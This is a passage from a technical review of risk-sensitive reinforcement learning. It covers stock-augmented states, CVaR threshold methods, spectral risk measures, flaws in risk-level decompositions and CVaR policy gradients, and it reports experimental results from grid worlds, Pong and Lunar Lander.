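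Applying the utility to each reward separately made four rewards of 1 count as 4. Under the telescoping rule, they instead count as 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, which add up to 2, the square root of their total.

With discounting, the new reward is u(c + r) − u(c), and the new discount factor is the constant κ. For example, an agent with square-root utility and γ = 0.81 would learn with a discount factor of 0.9. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the construction works for expected utilities that are indifferent to γ. They assume that the new rewards have bounded averages and, for processes that never end, that u is Lipschitz. They also prove that no reward built from the stock can reproduce any other kind of objective. Keramati and Gutkin used the same reward in 2011, in a model of how animals keep quantities such as hunger near a set point.

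### What the distribution still adds

Ávila Pires and colleagues know of no objective for discounted processes that never end that can be optimised with distributional methods but not with this reward. They give two exceptions for processes with a fixed horizon and no discounting. In one, which they call arguably pathological, the rewards have such heavy tails that the average change in utility is infinite.

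The other is an objective that is not an expected utility. It scores a policy 1 if its total has no chance of being negative, and 0 otherwise. A mixture has no chance of a negative total exactly when none of its parts has one, so this objective is indifferent to mixtures. But a one-in-a-million chance of a loss lowers the score as much as a certain loss, which cannot happen with an expected utility. Distributional value iteration with stock can optimise this objective.

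The example settles the theoretical question, but it is a weak reason to learn return distributions. The worst possible return has its own recursion, and an agent that maximises it will rule out a negative total whenever that is possible. It needs only one number per state and doesn't have to track the stock. Learned distributions are also poorly suited to the task because quantile methods can miss rare losses.

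A stronger reason to keep the return distribution is that the designer can reuse it for any utility function. The telescoping reward has the utility function built in, so changing the utility means learning new values. An agent that has stored the return distributions of several policies can also combine the policies by following, in each state and for each stock, whichever one scores best on a new objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the originals if the objective meets their conditions.

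Suppose the workshop owner has the return distributions for always running the machine gently and for always running it hard, and now wants to minimise the expected shortfall below 11.2. The starting stock is then −11.2.

| Policy | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|
| Always hard | 1.60 |
| Always gentle | 1.20 |
| Best stored policy at each stock | 1.10 |
| Optimal policy | 1.04 |

The combined policy runs the machine gently in the first period, which takes the stock to −12.4. Running it hard then scores better, so the owner does that once. If the machine survives, the stock is −8.8, and running it gently is then certain to meet the target. This improvement requires no new learning, but reaching the optimum would take further rounds of policy iteration.

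### An agent that takes its target as an input

To test the idea with neural networks, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (Deep η-Networks, pronounced "din"), a version of the quantile algorithm with the stock as an additional input. For each state, stock and action, the network outputs about a hundred quantiles of the future return. The agent adds the current stock to each quantile, applies u, averages the results and takes the action with the highest average. It uses the same rule to choose the next action in its learning targets.

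In the first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 16 squares. One corner gave a reward of 2 for every step spent there, and another gave −1. The utility was −|x| and γ was 0.997, so a starting stock of −7 set a target discounted return of 7. The researchers trained the agent 30 times and tested each trained network on eight targets, changing only the starting stock.

| Target | Average return | Average error |
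|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| −2 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| −4 | −3.96 | 0.04 |
| −6 | −5.92 | 0.08 |
| −8 | −7.87 | 0.13 |

Most of the remaining error comes from discounting, which prevents the agent from achieving exact whole-number returns. Eight penalties of −1, collected as early as possible, add up to −7.87. Four early rewards of 2, followed by a walk to the other corner for one penalty, add up to 6.95. These match the agent's averages, so it seems to have planned combinations of rewards rather than just stopping when it had enough. When the researchers asked each agent for a return it had just produced, it missed by at most about 0.03. The target of −2 is an exception. Its average varied more between training runs, which suggests that in a few of them the agent had not learned it well.

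In a second grid, with only the positive reward and γ = ½, the agent matched targets between 0.06 and 1 to two decimal places. It did this by timing its visits to the rewarding corner, since each step of delay halves a reward's value.

Pong, an Atari game in which two players hit a ball back and forth, was a harder test. Each point won gives a reward of 1, and each point lost gives −1. The researchers asked the agent to reach particular discounted scores, including negative ones, and trained it 12 times.

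| Target | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the failure at a target of 4 to a lack of training data with such high returns. The target may also have been out of reach, because they had cut episodes to 25 seconds and discounting reduces the value of a point scored at the end to 0.32. If the agent scored at an even rate, it would need nearly seven points to reach a discounted return of 4, or about one every four seconds, without losing any.

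These experiments show that one network can pursue many targets, but not that it needs to learn distributions to do so. Since −|x| is an expected utility, an ordinary agent could be trained on the telescoping reward instead, but the researchers did not compare DηN with such an agent.

Another grid test shows how sensitive such agents can be to errors in their estimates. The agent had to reach an exit quickly while keeping its total reward above a floor. It used two stocks, one for time and one for reward. A direct route took three steps and lost about 6 in reward, while a five-step route lost none. With the floor at −7, the direct route was best, and the agent averaged 3.4 steps. With the floor at −6, the direct route was still just acceptable, but the agent usually avoided it and averaged 4.9 steps.

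The utility function multiplied any shortfall below the floor by 50. Raising this weight to 500 should hardly change the best policy, but the averages rose to 6.0 and 6.5 steps. This is probably because the larger weight magnifies small errors in the estimated shortfall, which makes a safe route look dangerous.

### The costs of the extra input

Adding the stock to the state turns even a small decision problem into one with a continuous state. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), costs lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, so the running total after 100 steps can be anything from 0 to 100. Rounding it to a grid with a spacing of 0.01 leaves 10,001 values for every original state. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues write in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that existing methods typically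 rely on such grids or on approximations of the value function.

A neural network can interpolate between stocks, but only if its training data cover them. Ávila Pires and colleagues found it essential to start training episodes from random stocks, which they drew from between −10 and 10 in the grids. This was not enough in Pong, where episodes lasted 375 steps instead of 16 and random starts probably produced little variety in the stocks later in an episode.

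The researchers solved the problem by editing recorded data. The ball in Pong moves the same way whatever the agent's stock, so a recorded step remains valid if a program replaces the stock before it with any other number and recalculates the stock after it. Because the agent learns about many stocks from the same experience, adding stock to the state requires much less extra experience than adding most other variables. Without this editing, the researchers could not reproduce their Pong results. But editing does not create new behaviour, so an agent that has never won four points in quick succession cannot learn how to do so from edited data.

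Discounting adds a further difficulty because it can make the stock grow without limit. At γ = 0.997, a stock that receives no rewards triples in 375 steps. Over the usual thirty-minute limit for an Atari game, which is 27,000 steps at the speed used here, a stock of 1 would grow to about 10³⁵. Long before then, future rewards can no longer offset the stock. An agent below its target cannot make up the shortfall, and one far above its target is no longer at risk of falling short. This is why the researchers shortened the games. The effect follows from the objective, since rewards after the first minute barely change a return discounted from the start, but it also gives the network inputs of vastly different sizes.

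One practical response is to give the network the undiscounted total instead, as the agent in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does. This agent combines a distributional critic with an actor trained on expected utility. It takes its constraint limits from the starting stock, so a user can change them without retraining. The undiscounted total doesn't inflate, but with γ below 1 it no longer determines the discounted total on which the theory relies. The paper reports strong results but leaves open whether there is a principled reason for the choice.

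## Optimising CVaR and related measures of the whole return

Stock removes the problem of past reward but not that of chance branches, so it does not by itself make CVaR solvable. CVaR can be optimised by splitting the task into an inner problem that maximises an expected utility and an outer search over a single number.

### Turning CVaR into an expected utility

The expected utility of a mixture of two returns is the weighted average of their expected utilities, but its CVaR can differ from the weighted average of their CVaRs. At α = ½, a certain return of 1 has a CVaR of 1 and a certain return of 20 has a CVaR of 20, but an even chance of either has a CVaR of 1, not the average of 10.5. This happens because CVaR averages the outcomes up to a quantile, and mixing moves that quantile. If the quantile stayed fixed, the score would be an expected utility.

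The threshold formula from the first section, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, uses this fact. Write its value at a threshold s as

h(s) = s − (1/α) E[max(s − G, 0)]

Raising s slightly raises the first term by the same amount, and raises the expected shortfall by that amount times the probability that G is below s. The slope of h is therefore 1 − P(G < s)/α. It is positive while less than α of the probability lies below s, and negative once more than α does, so h is highest at the α-quantile, q. Only the quantiles of levels below α fall short of q, so

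E[max(q − G, 0)] = ∫₀^α (q − F⁻¹(t)) dt = αq − α · CVaR_α(G)

Substituting this into h(q) leaves exactly CVaR_α(G).

In the earlier coin example, the agent receives 20 half the time, and otherwise chooses between a sure 1 and a fair gamble between 0 and 10. At α = ½, the formula gives these values of h:

| Threshold s | Plan to take the 1 | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
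| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 22 | −1 | 3 |

The highest value in each column is that plan's CVaR, which is 1 for one plan and 5 for the other. One can find the best plan by comparing these two values, or by finding the better plan in each row and then comparing rows. Both methods give 5. Working by rows is easier because each row fixes the threshold, which makes the objective an expected utility.

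Fixing the threshold also removes the time inconsistency. With s = 10, an agent that has missed the 20 expects to fall short of the threshold by 9 if it takes the 1 and by 5 if it gambles, so it gambles as planned.

### Searching over thresholds

Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 reduction applies this to decision processes. For a threshold s, the agent starts with a stock of −s and maximises the average of min(c + G, 0). This utility meets all the conditions for stock-based methods, so there is an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the stock. Bäuerle and Ott also showed that a best threshold exists.

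The level α is used only to compare thresholds, not to solve the inner problem, so a program that has solved the inner problem for every stock can find the best policy for every α.

It is safer to try a whole grid of thresholds than to search step by step. In the table, the better of the two values rises to 1, stays there between thresholds of 1 and 2, and then rises to 5. A search that starts at a threshold of 1 and moves only while this value improves would stop there.

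Ávila Pires and colleagues give an error guarantee for this grid search. Suppose the policy's expected shortfall is within ε of the smallest possible at every threshold, and the grid has spacing ε. They state that the resulting CVaR is then within 4ε of the best. Their proof omits a factor of 1/α, however, so the bound holds as stated only when α is at least ⅓. Lowering the best threshold to the nearest grid point costs at most ε, and the error in the shortfall costs at most ε/α, which gives a bound of

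(1 + 1/α)ε

This is 11ε at α = 0.1 and 101ε at α = 0.01. The grid must also cover the best threshold. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, a grid spanning the range of possible returns is wide enough, but in general Ávila Pires and colleagues leave the grid's range to be chosen case by case.

### One network for every risk level

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the method with DηN, their agent that takes its stock as an input. On a grid of 16 squares, one corner gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Another gave 3 and ended it, but each square next to that corner gave −2 half the time. They trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained network for 200 episodes at each value of α, changing only the starting stock. At low α the agent went to the safe corner, and as α rose it went to the risky one more often.

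The behaviour changed in the right direction, but at low α the choice made very little difference to CVaR. With γ = 0.997, the shortest risky route returns 2.982 or 0.988 with equal probability, and the safe route returns 0.994. For any α up to ½, choosing the risky corner lowers CVaR by only 0.006.

In some episodes the agent collected nothing, which is a bad result at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to estimation errors that make the expected shortfall look like zero for every action, so the agent chooses among them at random. Its stock is usually negative, and discounting inflates the deficit until no future reward can offset it. In theory, an agent in that position should maximise its average return, because every unit of reward reduces the shortfall equally. The failure probably comes from errors in the network's estimates for such extreme stocks. Searching for the threshold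 with the same flawed estimates can worsen the problem, because the search favours thresholds at which the network overestimates how well the agent will do.

The researchers also used DηN to maximise the average of the best fraction α of outcomes, which they call optimistic CVaR. This objective suits a search for rare successes, where failed attempts do little harm. Its formula takes a minimum over thresholds, and swapping that minimum with the agent's maximum can change the result unless the agent may randomise. At α = ¾, a sure 8 and an even chance of 0 or 12 both score 8, but tossing a coin to decide between them scores 9.33. Ávila Pires and colleagues' guarantee for this measure therefore depends on how the agent breaks ties.

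In their test, the riskiest path returned about 4.5 with probability ⅛ and nothing with probability ⅛. At α = 0.01, the agent obtained the top return about an eighth of the time but received nothing in only about 3% of episodes. After one failure, the top return was no longer possible, so all actions had equal value and the agent moved at random, which usually led it to some reward. With α near 1, it averaged 2.6 out of a possible 2.99. The researchers attribute the shortfall to errors in the chosen starting stock.

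### Weighted mixtures of CVaR levels

CVaR at a single level depends only on the part of the return distribution below its quantile. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels, possibly including the mean, which is CVaR at α = 1. Spectral risk measures are the distortion risk measures that never give a higher quantile more weight than a lower one. The lottery from the first section has a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2 at α = ½, so a spectral risk measure that weights the two equally has a value of 4.

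Each level αᵢ, with weight wᵢ, has its own threshold sᵢ, and the score is the largest value of

Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ − (1/αᵢ) E[max(sᵢ − G, 0)])

For fixed thresholds, this is the expectation of a concave, piecewise linear utility whose slope changes at the thresholds. The inner problem is again solvable, but the outer search now covers every combination of thresholds. Ten levels with 100 candidate thresholds each give 10²⁰ combinations. In 2021, Bäuerle and Glauner used general-purpose global optimisation for this search.

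Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, avoid the search by alternating between two steps:

1. **Outer step.** Take the return distribution of the current policy from the start, and set each threshold to the matching quantile. For that policy, no other thresholds score higher.
2. **Inner step.** Keep the thresholds fixed and learn the best policy for the resulting utility. The state includes the discounted reward so far and the discount factor γᵗ, and a quantile network estimates the distribution of the future return.

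Here the learned distribution does something that an average cannot, because it supplies all the thresholds at once.

If both steps are exact, neither can lower the score, but the process may stop before reaching the best policy. In the coin example, if the first policy takes the sure 1, the lowest median of its return is 1, and at a threshold of 1 taking the sure 1 is the better plan. The method therefore keeps this policy, with a CVaR of 1 instead of 5. Moghimi and Ku prove only that their scores rise towards a lower bound on the optimum. Searching over all thresholds would require including every threshold in the state, which they consider impractical.

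In a simulated market where prices drift back towards an average, agents trained for CVaR at α = 0.5 scored 0.27 on that measure with their alternating method, 0.28 with threshold search and 0.14 with distorted action selection. The alternating method thus found policies about as good as those from threshold search, despite its weaker guarantee. At α = 0.2, however, distorted action selection did best even though it lacks a sound objective, scoring −0.17 against −0.21 for the alternating method and −0.27 for threshold search.

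A harder test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land in gusty wind:

| Method and training objective | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantile agent, mean | 32.7 | 3.8 | −24.8 |
| Distorted action selection, CVaR at 0.2 | 18.5 | −2.7 | −18.8 |
| Threshold search, CVaR at 0.2 | 11.9 | −4.8 | −19.1 |
| Alternating method, CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 | 3.4 | −13.5 |
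| Alternating method, mean | 27.4 | 10.2 | −8.1 |
| Alternating method, half mean and half CVaR at 0.2 | 31.7 | 14.2 | −2.9 |

With the alternating method, training for CVaR at 0.2 gave a worse CVaR at 0.2 than training for the mean. Moghimi and Ku point to a known problem called blindness to success, in which an agent that optimises only its worst outcomes learns little from its good ones. Giving half the weight to the mean seems to restore the information from good outcomes. But results varied greatly between training runs, and the standard deviations in the last column range from 4 to 32, so the order of the rows is uncertain.

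The return distribution also shows how cautious a policy is later in an episode. The risk level at a later state is the probability, from that state, that the total will end at or below q, where q is the α-quantile of the total at the start. (If several outcomes tie at q, the calculation needs a correction.) In the coin example, q can be 10 for the gambling policy. Once the policy misses the 20, its total cannot exceed 10, so its risk level rises from ½ to 1. At that point, the best policy for the original CVaR maximises the average.

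### Using the risk level as the state

Since the risk level changes in a regular way, one might track it instead of past reward. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed this in 2015. They started from another way of writing CVaR, as the lowest average that an imagined opponent can produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each by at most 1/α. Pflug and Pichler had shown how to do this one transition at a time:

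CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σₓ′ p(x′) ξ(x′) CVaR_{αξ(x′)}(G | x′)

The opponent multiplies the probability of each next state x′ by a factor ξ(x′) between 0 and 1/α, chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The risk level in x′ becomes αξ(x′). In the coin example, the opponent doubles the probability of the branch without the 20, which raises the risk level there from ½ to 1.

For control, Chow and colleagues stored the best achievable CVaR for each pair of state and risk level α, and chose the best action in each. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while the reward collected so far may have no useful bounds. A single table also seemed to cover every starting α. Many later algorithms adopted the method.

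In 2023, Hau and colleagues showed that the method can fail however finely it divides the risk levels. A small process shows how. Half the time the agent receives 10 and the episode ends. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure 4, a fair gamble between 0 and 20, and a fair gamble between 2 and 11. At α = ½, the three choices have CVaRs of 4, 5 and 6 from the start, so the last one is best. The method, however, compares their CVaRs at the risk level the agent has when it chooses:

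| Risk level at the choice | Sure 4 | 0 or 20 | 2 or 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.625 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 6.5 |

The gamble between 2 and 11 does not have the highest score at any risk level, so the method never selects it. The method calculates a risk level of 0.625 and a CVaR of 0.625 · 4 + 0.375 · 10 = 6.25, but no policy achieves that CVaR. The agent gets 4 or 5, depending on how it breaks the tie.

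The method gets the order of choices wrong. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy, and the opponent then picks the worst probabilities for that policy. If the agent chose the sure 4, the opponent would raise the risk level to 1, and if the agent chose either gamble, the opponent would leave the level at 0.5. The method instead lets the agent respond after the opponent has chosen one risk level. Hau and colleagues found this swap of the maximum and minimum in the original proof. The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. They also prove that a similar method works for control with VaR.

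Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure by asking when the stored value of a policy is correct. They restrict their analysis to deterministic policies over a fixed horizon. The stored value is never below the policy's true CVaR. The two are equal exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point in every possible history so that three requirements hold together:

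- The risk levels reproduce the opponent's worst probabilities for whole histories.
- They obey the limits on the opponent at every transition.
- At those risk levels, the policy takes the actions that it actually took.

Suppose the agent in the example breaks the tie at a risk level of 0.625 by taking the sure 4. Its true CVaR is then 4. The worst half of its outcomes all come from the branch with the choice, so the risk level there would have to be 1. But at that level its policy is to gamble between 0 and 20. This conflict is why the stored value of 6.25 is too high.

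Godbout and Durand also prove that no algorithm can produce one table that works for every starting α. In their example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state at a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. The same conflict arises in the process above, where the agent reaches the choice at a risk level of ½ whether it starts at α = ¼ or α = ½, but should take the sure 4 in the first case and gamble between 2 and 11 in the second.

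They conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and they describe threshold methods as having the same restriction. But threshold methods do not need separate training, because the inner problem does not depend on α. In the example, the best threshold is 4 for α = ¼ and 10 for α = ½, so the agent reaches the choice with a different stock in each case and can act differently.

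### Rewarding progress towards the threshold

Threshold methods have a practical difficulty of their own. In Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, the value of a state x with stock c is

v(x, c) = maxₐ γ E[v(x′, c′)]

with no reward at any step. All the information about the shortfall arrives at the end of the episode, and in a process that never ends it does not arrive at all. If a program starts with a value of 0 everywhere, every update multiplies 0 by γ and leaves it at 0. Muni and colleagues prove that 0 is the only bounded solution of this recursion.

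The true value is unbounded, since an agent that starts a million below its threshold will end with a shortfall of roughly a million. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence proof therefore requires a starting guess from a special class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce in a neural network. Distributional value iteration avoids the problem because it stores returns instead of shortfalls. If its starting guess is a return of 0, the implied shortfall is the distance to the threshold.

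In February 2026, Muni and colleagues proposed measuring how much the agent reduces its shortfall compared with receiving nothing more. The reward at each step becomes

min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0)

Suppose the threshold is 10, there is no discounting, and the agent receives rewards of 4, then 8, then 3. The new rewards are 4, 6 and 0, because only 6 of the 8 is needed to reach the threshold and the final 3 is surplus. They add up to 10, which is the starting shortfall of 10 minus the final shortfall of 0.

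This is the telescoping reward described earlier, applied to the utility min(x, 0). Ávila Pires and colleagues had already given the general form in 2025. Muni and colleagues added guarantees for CVaR. If rewards lie between −R and R, the new values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), and repeated updates converge from any bounded guess. The program can also limit the stock to the same range without changing the optimum, which keeps discounting from inflating the stock without limit. Beyond that range, the agent either cannot reach the threshold or cannot fall short of it, so the exact stock no longer matters.

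To store the values in a table, a program rounds the stock to a grid with spacing Δ. Rounding down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR when rewards are never positive, and rounding up gives an upper bound. (Subtracting a constant from every reward makes them all negative without changing the best policy.) Each bound is within

γΔ/((1 − γ)α)

of the best CVaR. Following the policy from the lower calculation guarantees a CVaR at least as high as the lower bound. But the guarantee is expensive. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, an error of at most 1 requires about 200,000 stock values for each original state.

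They also give a version of Q-learning that updates the values for every stock after each observed transition, much as stock editing does. It converges to the solution on the grid if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The algorithm stores one number for each state, stock and action, so optimising CVaR does not require learning a return distribution.

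In the experiment, a robot crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater, and it sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. With 5,000 stock values, one run covered risk levels α from 0.01 to 1. At low α, both Q-learning and value iteration achieved a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. The two algorithms agreed closely except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot began to prefer a longer, safer route. The upper and lower bounds converged as the grid of stock values became finer. These results confirm that the method finds cautious policies in a small problem, but they don't show how much the denser reward speeds up learning, because the comparison was with a risk-neutral policy and not with the older recursion.

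### Putting the whole distribution into the state

*Yet another distributional Bellman equation*, by Bäuerle and colleagues, enlarges the problem without using thresholds. Each state in the enlarged problem is the joint probability distribution of the agent's original state and its total reward so far. Each action is a rule that specifies what the agent will do for every combination of state and total. Muni and colleagues also discuss the paper's operator.

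Write F for the current distribution, T^π(F) for the distribution one step later under rule π, and H for the criterion applied to the final distribution. The recursion is

J_N(F) = H(F), and J_n(F) = max over π of J_{n+1}(T^π(F))

In the coin example, the distribution after the toss includes both the branch with the 20 and the branch with the choice, so the planner can account for the fact that gambling raises the CVaR of the whole return from 1 to 5. The recursion also handles the earlier example of two rooms, in which the designer wants returns of 0 and 1 to be equally likely. The planner chooses for both rooms together, so it can take 0 in one and 1 in the other.

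Once the planner has chosen its rules, it can calculate the whole sequence of distributions in advance. The agent then needs only its state, its total so far and the current step, although it may have to randomise its actions.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon, this finds an optimal policy for any upper semicontinuous criterion, roughly one whose score cannot suddenly drop when a sequence of distributions reaches its limit. For processes that never end, they show that an optimal stationary policy may not exist, but that some optimal policy does if the criterion is Lipschitz.

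The drawback of this generality is the size of the enlarged state. With 10 original states and 100 possible totals, describing one distribution takes 999 numbers, and planning requires a value for every such distribution. Muni and colleagues add that the operator has the same sparse rewards as Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, because the criterion applies only at the end.

### Choosing between the methods

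| Method | What it adds to the state | What its theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold search with return distributions | Stock | A CVaR within (1 + 1/α)ε of the best, for every α |
| Threshold search with redistributed reward | Stock, limited to a fixed range | Upper and lower bounds on the best CVaR that meet as the grid becomes finer |
| Alternating thresholds and policies | Discounted reward so far, and γᵗ | For spectral measures, a score that does not fall between rounds but may stop below the best |
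| Changing risk level | A number between 0 and 1 | Correct evaluation of policies that ignore the risk level, but no guarantee for control |
| Joint distribution as the state | The distribution of states and totals | An optimal policy for a wide range of criteria, with a fixed horizon |

When the process is small enough to store in a table, redistributed reward has the most useful guarantee for CVaR, because the designer can check how far the policy might be from optimal. With neural networks, none of these guarantees covers the network's errors. The Lunar Lander results suggest giving the mean some weight even when only the tail matters. A spectral measure does this directly. A mixture of the mean and one CVaR level still needs only one threshold, so a designer can search for it on a grid instead of using alternating steps that may get stuck.

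## Searching for policies without a Bellman optimality equation

The methods so far choose actions by comparing scores in each state, and they need enlarged states or threshold searches to make that comparison valid. Policy gradient methods avoid this comparison by writing the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ, running it for many full episodes, and changing θ in a direction that raises the CVaR of the returns. They use the return distribution only to evaluate complete policies.

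In the coin example, the agent receives 20 half the time and otherwise chooses between a sure 1 and a fair gamble between 0 and 10. If it gambles with probability p, the CVaR of the whole episode at α = ½ is 1 + 4p. The slope is 4 at every p, so a gradient method raises p until the agent always gambles. An agent that instead compares the CVaRs of the two options when it reaches the choice takes the sure 1.

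### The gradient of CVaR

In the threshold formula, CVaR is the maximum over s of s − (1/α)E[max(s − G, 0)], reached at the α-quantile q. A small change in θ also moves q, but at a maximum the slope in s is zero, so the movement of q has no first-order effect. One can therefore hold q fixed:

∇CVaR_α(G) = −(1/α) ∇E[max(q − G, 0)]

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the former depend on θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives

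∇CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) E[1{G ≤ q} · (G − q) · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | xₜ)]

Here 1{G ≤ q} is 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for the rest, and ∇log π_θ(a | x) is the direction in θ that makes action a more likely in state x. Since G − q is never positive in the tail, the method learns only by making the actions of tail episodes less likely.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives this formula for continuous returns by differentiating the tail average directly. Its algorithm runs N episodes, estimates q as the αN-th lowest return, and averages over the episodes with returns at or below it. The resulting estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, which is enough to prove convergence to a local optimum. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) proves a similar result for objectives that combine the mean with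 CVaR.

Unlike an ordinary policy gradient, this one does not allow another constant in place of q. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between returns of 100 and 110, and picks the 110 with probability 0.6. At α = ½, the slope of CVaR in that probability is 20. Weighting the worst half of episodes by G instead of G − q gives a slope of about −163, because each return of 100 then counts in favour of the choice that produced it. Tamar and colleagues show with another example that this error can be arbitrarily large.

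A local optimum can also be a poor one. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent twice chooses between a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. If it gambles with probability p each time, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is

−10 − 10p + 9p²

for p up to about 0.76. This falls until p reaches 5/9 and rises after that. An agent that starts at p = ½ therefore drifts towards always paying, which is worth −10, while one that starts at 0.6 ends up always gambling, which is worth 79. The gradient is correct at every p, but it reflects only the effect of small changes.

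### Why most episodes carry no signal

With 400 episodes per batch and α = 0.05, only the worst 20 episodes affect the gradient. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α compared with an ordinary policy gradient. They also analyse a worse problem, the blindness to success that Moghimi and Ku suspected in Lunar Lander. If more than a fraction α of episodes share the lowest return, then q equals that return, G − q is 0 for every episode in the tail, and the gradient is zero.

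They prove that an agent rarely escapes by luck. Suppose a fraction β of the policy's returns, larger than α, have the lowest value. The probability that any of the next n batches of N episodes gets past this flat tail is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the bound is about one in 80 million for a million batches. Larger batches make it smaller.

Their Guarded Maze shows the effect. Reaching the goal adds 16 to the return, and each step subtracts 1, for up to 32 steps. On the short route, a guard is present in a fifth of episodes and, when present, subtracts 32 on average. The long route gives the best CVaR at 0.05. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes had all run out of time with a return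 of −32, so the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes. It starts training at α = 1 and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of the run, so that good episodes count early on. It also uses a separate sampler to make dangerous conditions more common, here a guard who appears more often or charges more, and reweights the episodes to correct for this. The agent learned the short route with only the first change, and still ignored its successful episodes with only the second. It learned the long route with both.

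CeSoR also reduced the CVaR of costs by 28% in a driving simulation at α = 0.01, where the standard CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than a risk-neutral agent. The method needs some control over training conditions, such as using a simulator or choosing which roads to collect driving data on, but many agents cannot control which hazards they encounter.

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, instead extract some signal from every episode. For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, they rewrite the objective as

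α · CVaR_α(G) = E[Σₜ wₜRₜ]

where wₜ is the probability, given everything up to and including the reward Rₜ, that the episode will end in the tail. The formula is exact if no single return at q has positive probability, and otherwise nearly so if that probability is small. In the coin example, for an agent that always gambles, the 20 has weight 0, because an episode that contains it cannot end in the worst half. If the agent misses the 20, later rewards have weight 1, so the weighted objective in that branch is the ordinary average, which favours the gamble.

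If the policy is Markov, the weight depends only on the time, the next state, and the reward so far relative to q, so a network can learn to predict it. Changing the policy also changes the weights, so Kim and Min add correction terms. These terms matter when rewards are positive, because an action that lifts an episode out of the tail reduces the weight of its own reward. The weights alone can then favour the worse action, as in the example with 100 and 110. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) develops the same idea into a Q-learning algorithm that also uses every episode.

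### What a distributional critic adds

Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use learned return distributions in place of sampled outcomes. They differentiate the distributional Bellman equation itself. Write η(x, a) for the return distribution after action a in state x, and let

g(x) = Σₐ ∇π_θ(a | x) · η(x, a)

This is the direct effect on the return distribution of changing the policy in state x. The gradient of the whole return distribution is the expected sum of g(xₜ) over the states that an episode visits, after moving each outcome z in g(xₜ) to

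r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗz

(Yu and colleagues work with costs, and their closed form reverses the order of the discounts. Their step-by-step recursion gives the order shown here.)

The program thus adds the reward already collected on the sampled path to the critic's distribution of future returns, and measures how far the total falls below q. In the coin example, the quantile q is 10 once the agent gambles with some probability. If the agent has missed the 20, taking the sure 1 leaves it 9 short, while gambling leaves it 5 short on average, so the gradient favours the gamble. The earlier actors, which train on a distorted critic, omit both the past reward and the shared threshold, so they would favour the 1.

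The critic does not need stock as an input for this because, for a fixed Markov policy, the future return depends only on the current state and action. The program can add past reward afterwards. The critic also uses data better. If the agent gambles and wins 10, the sampling formula gives that episode a weight of 0, but the critic's distribution still includes the chance of losing.

In practice, Yu and colleagues use a categorical critic with N fixed grid points. They prove that the best CVaR under this approximation is within ε of the true best if

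N ≥ (z_max − z_min)²/(α²(1 − γ)ε²) + 1

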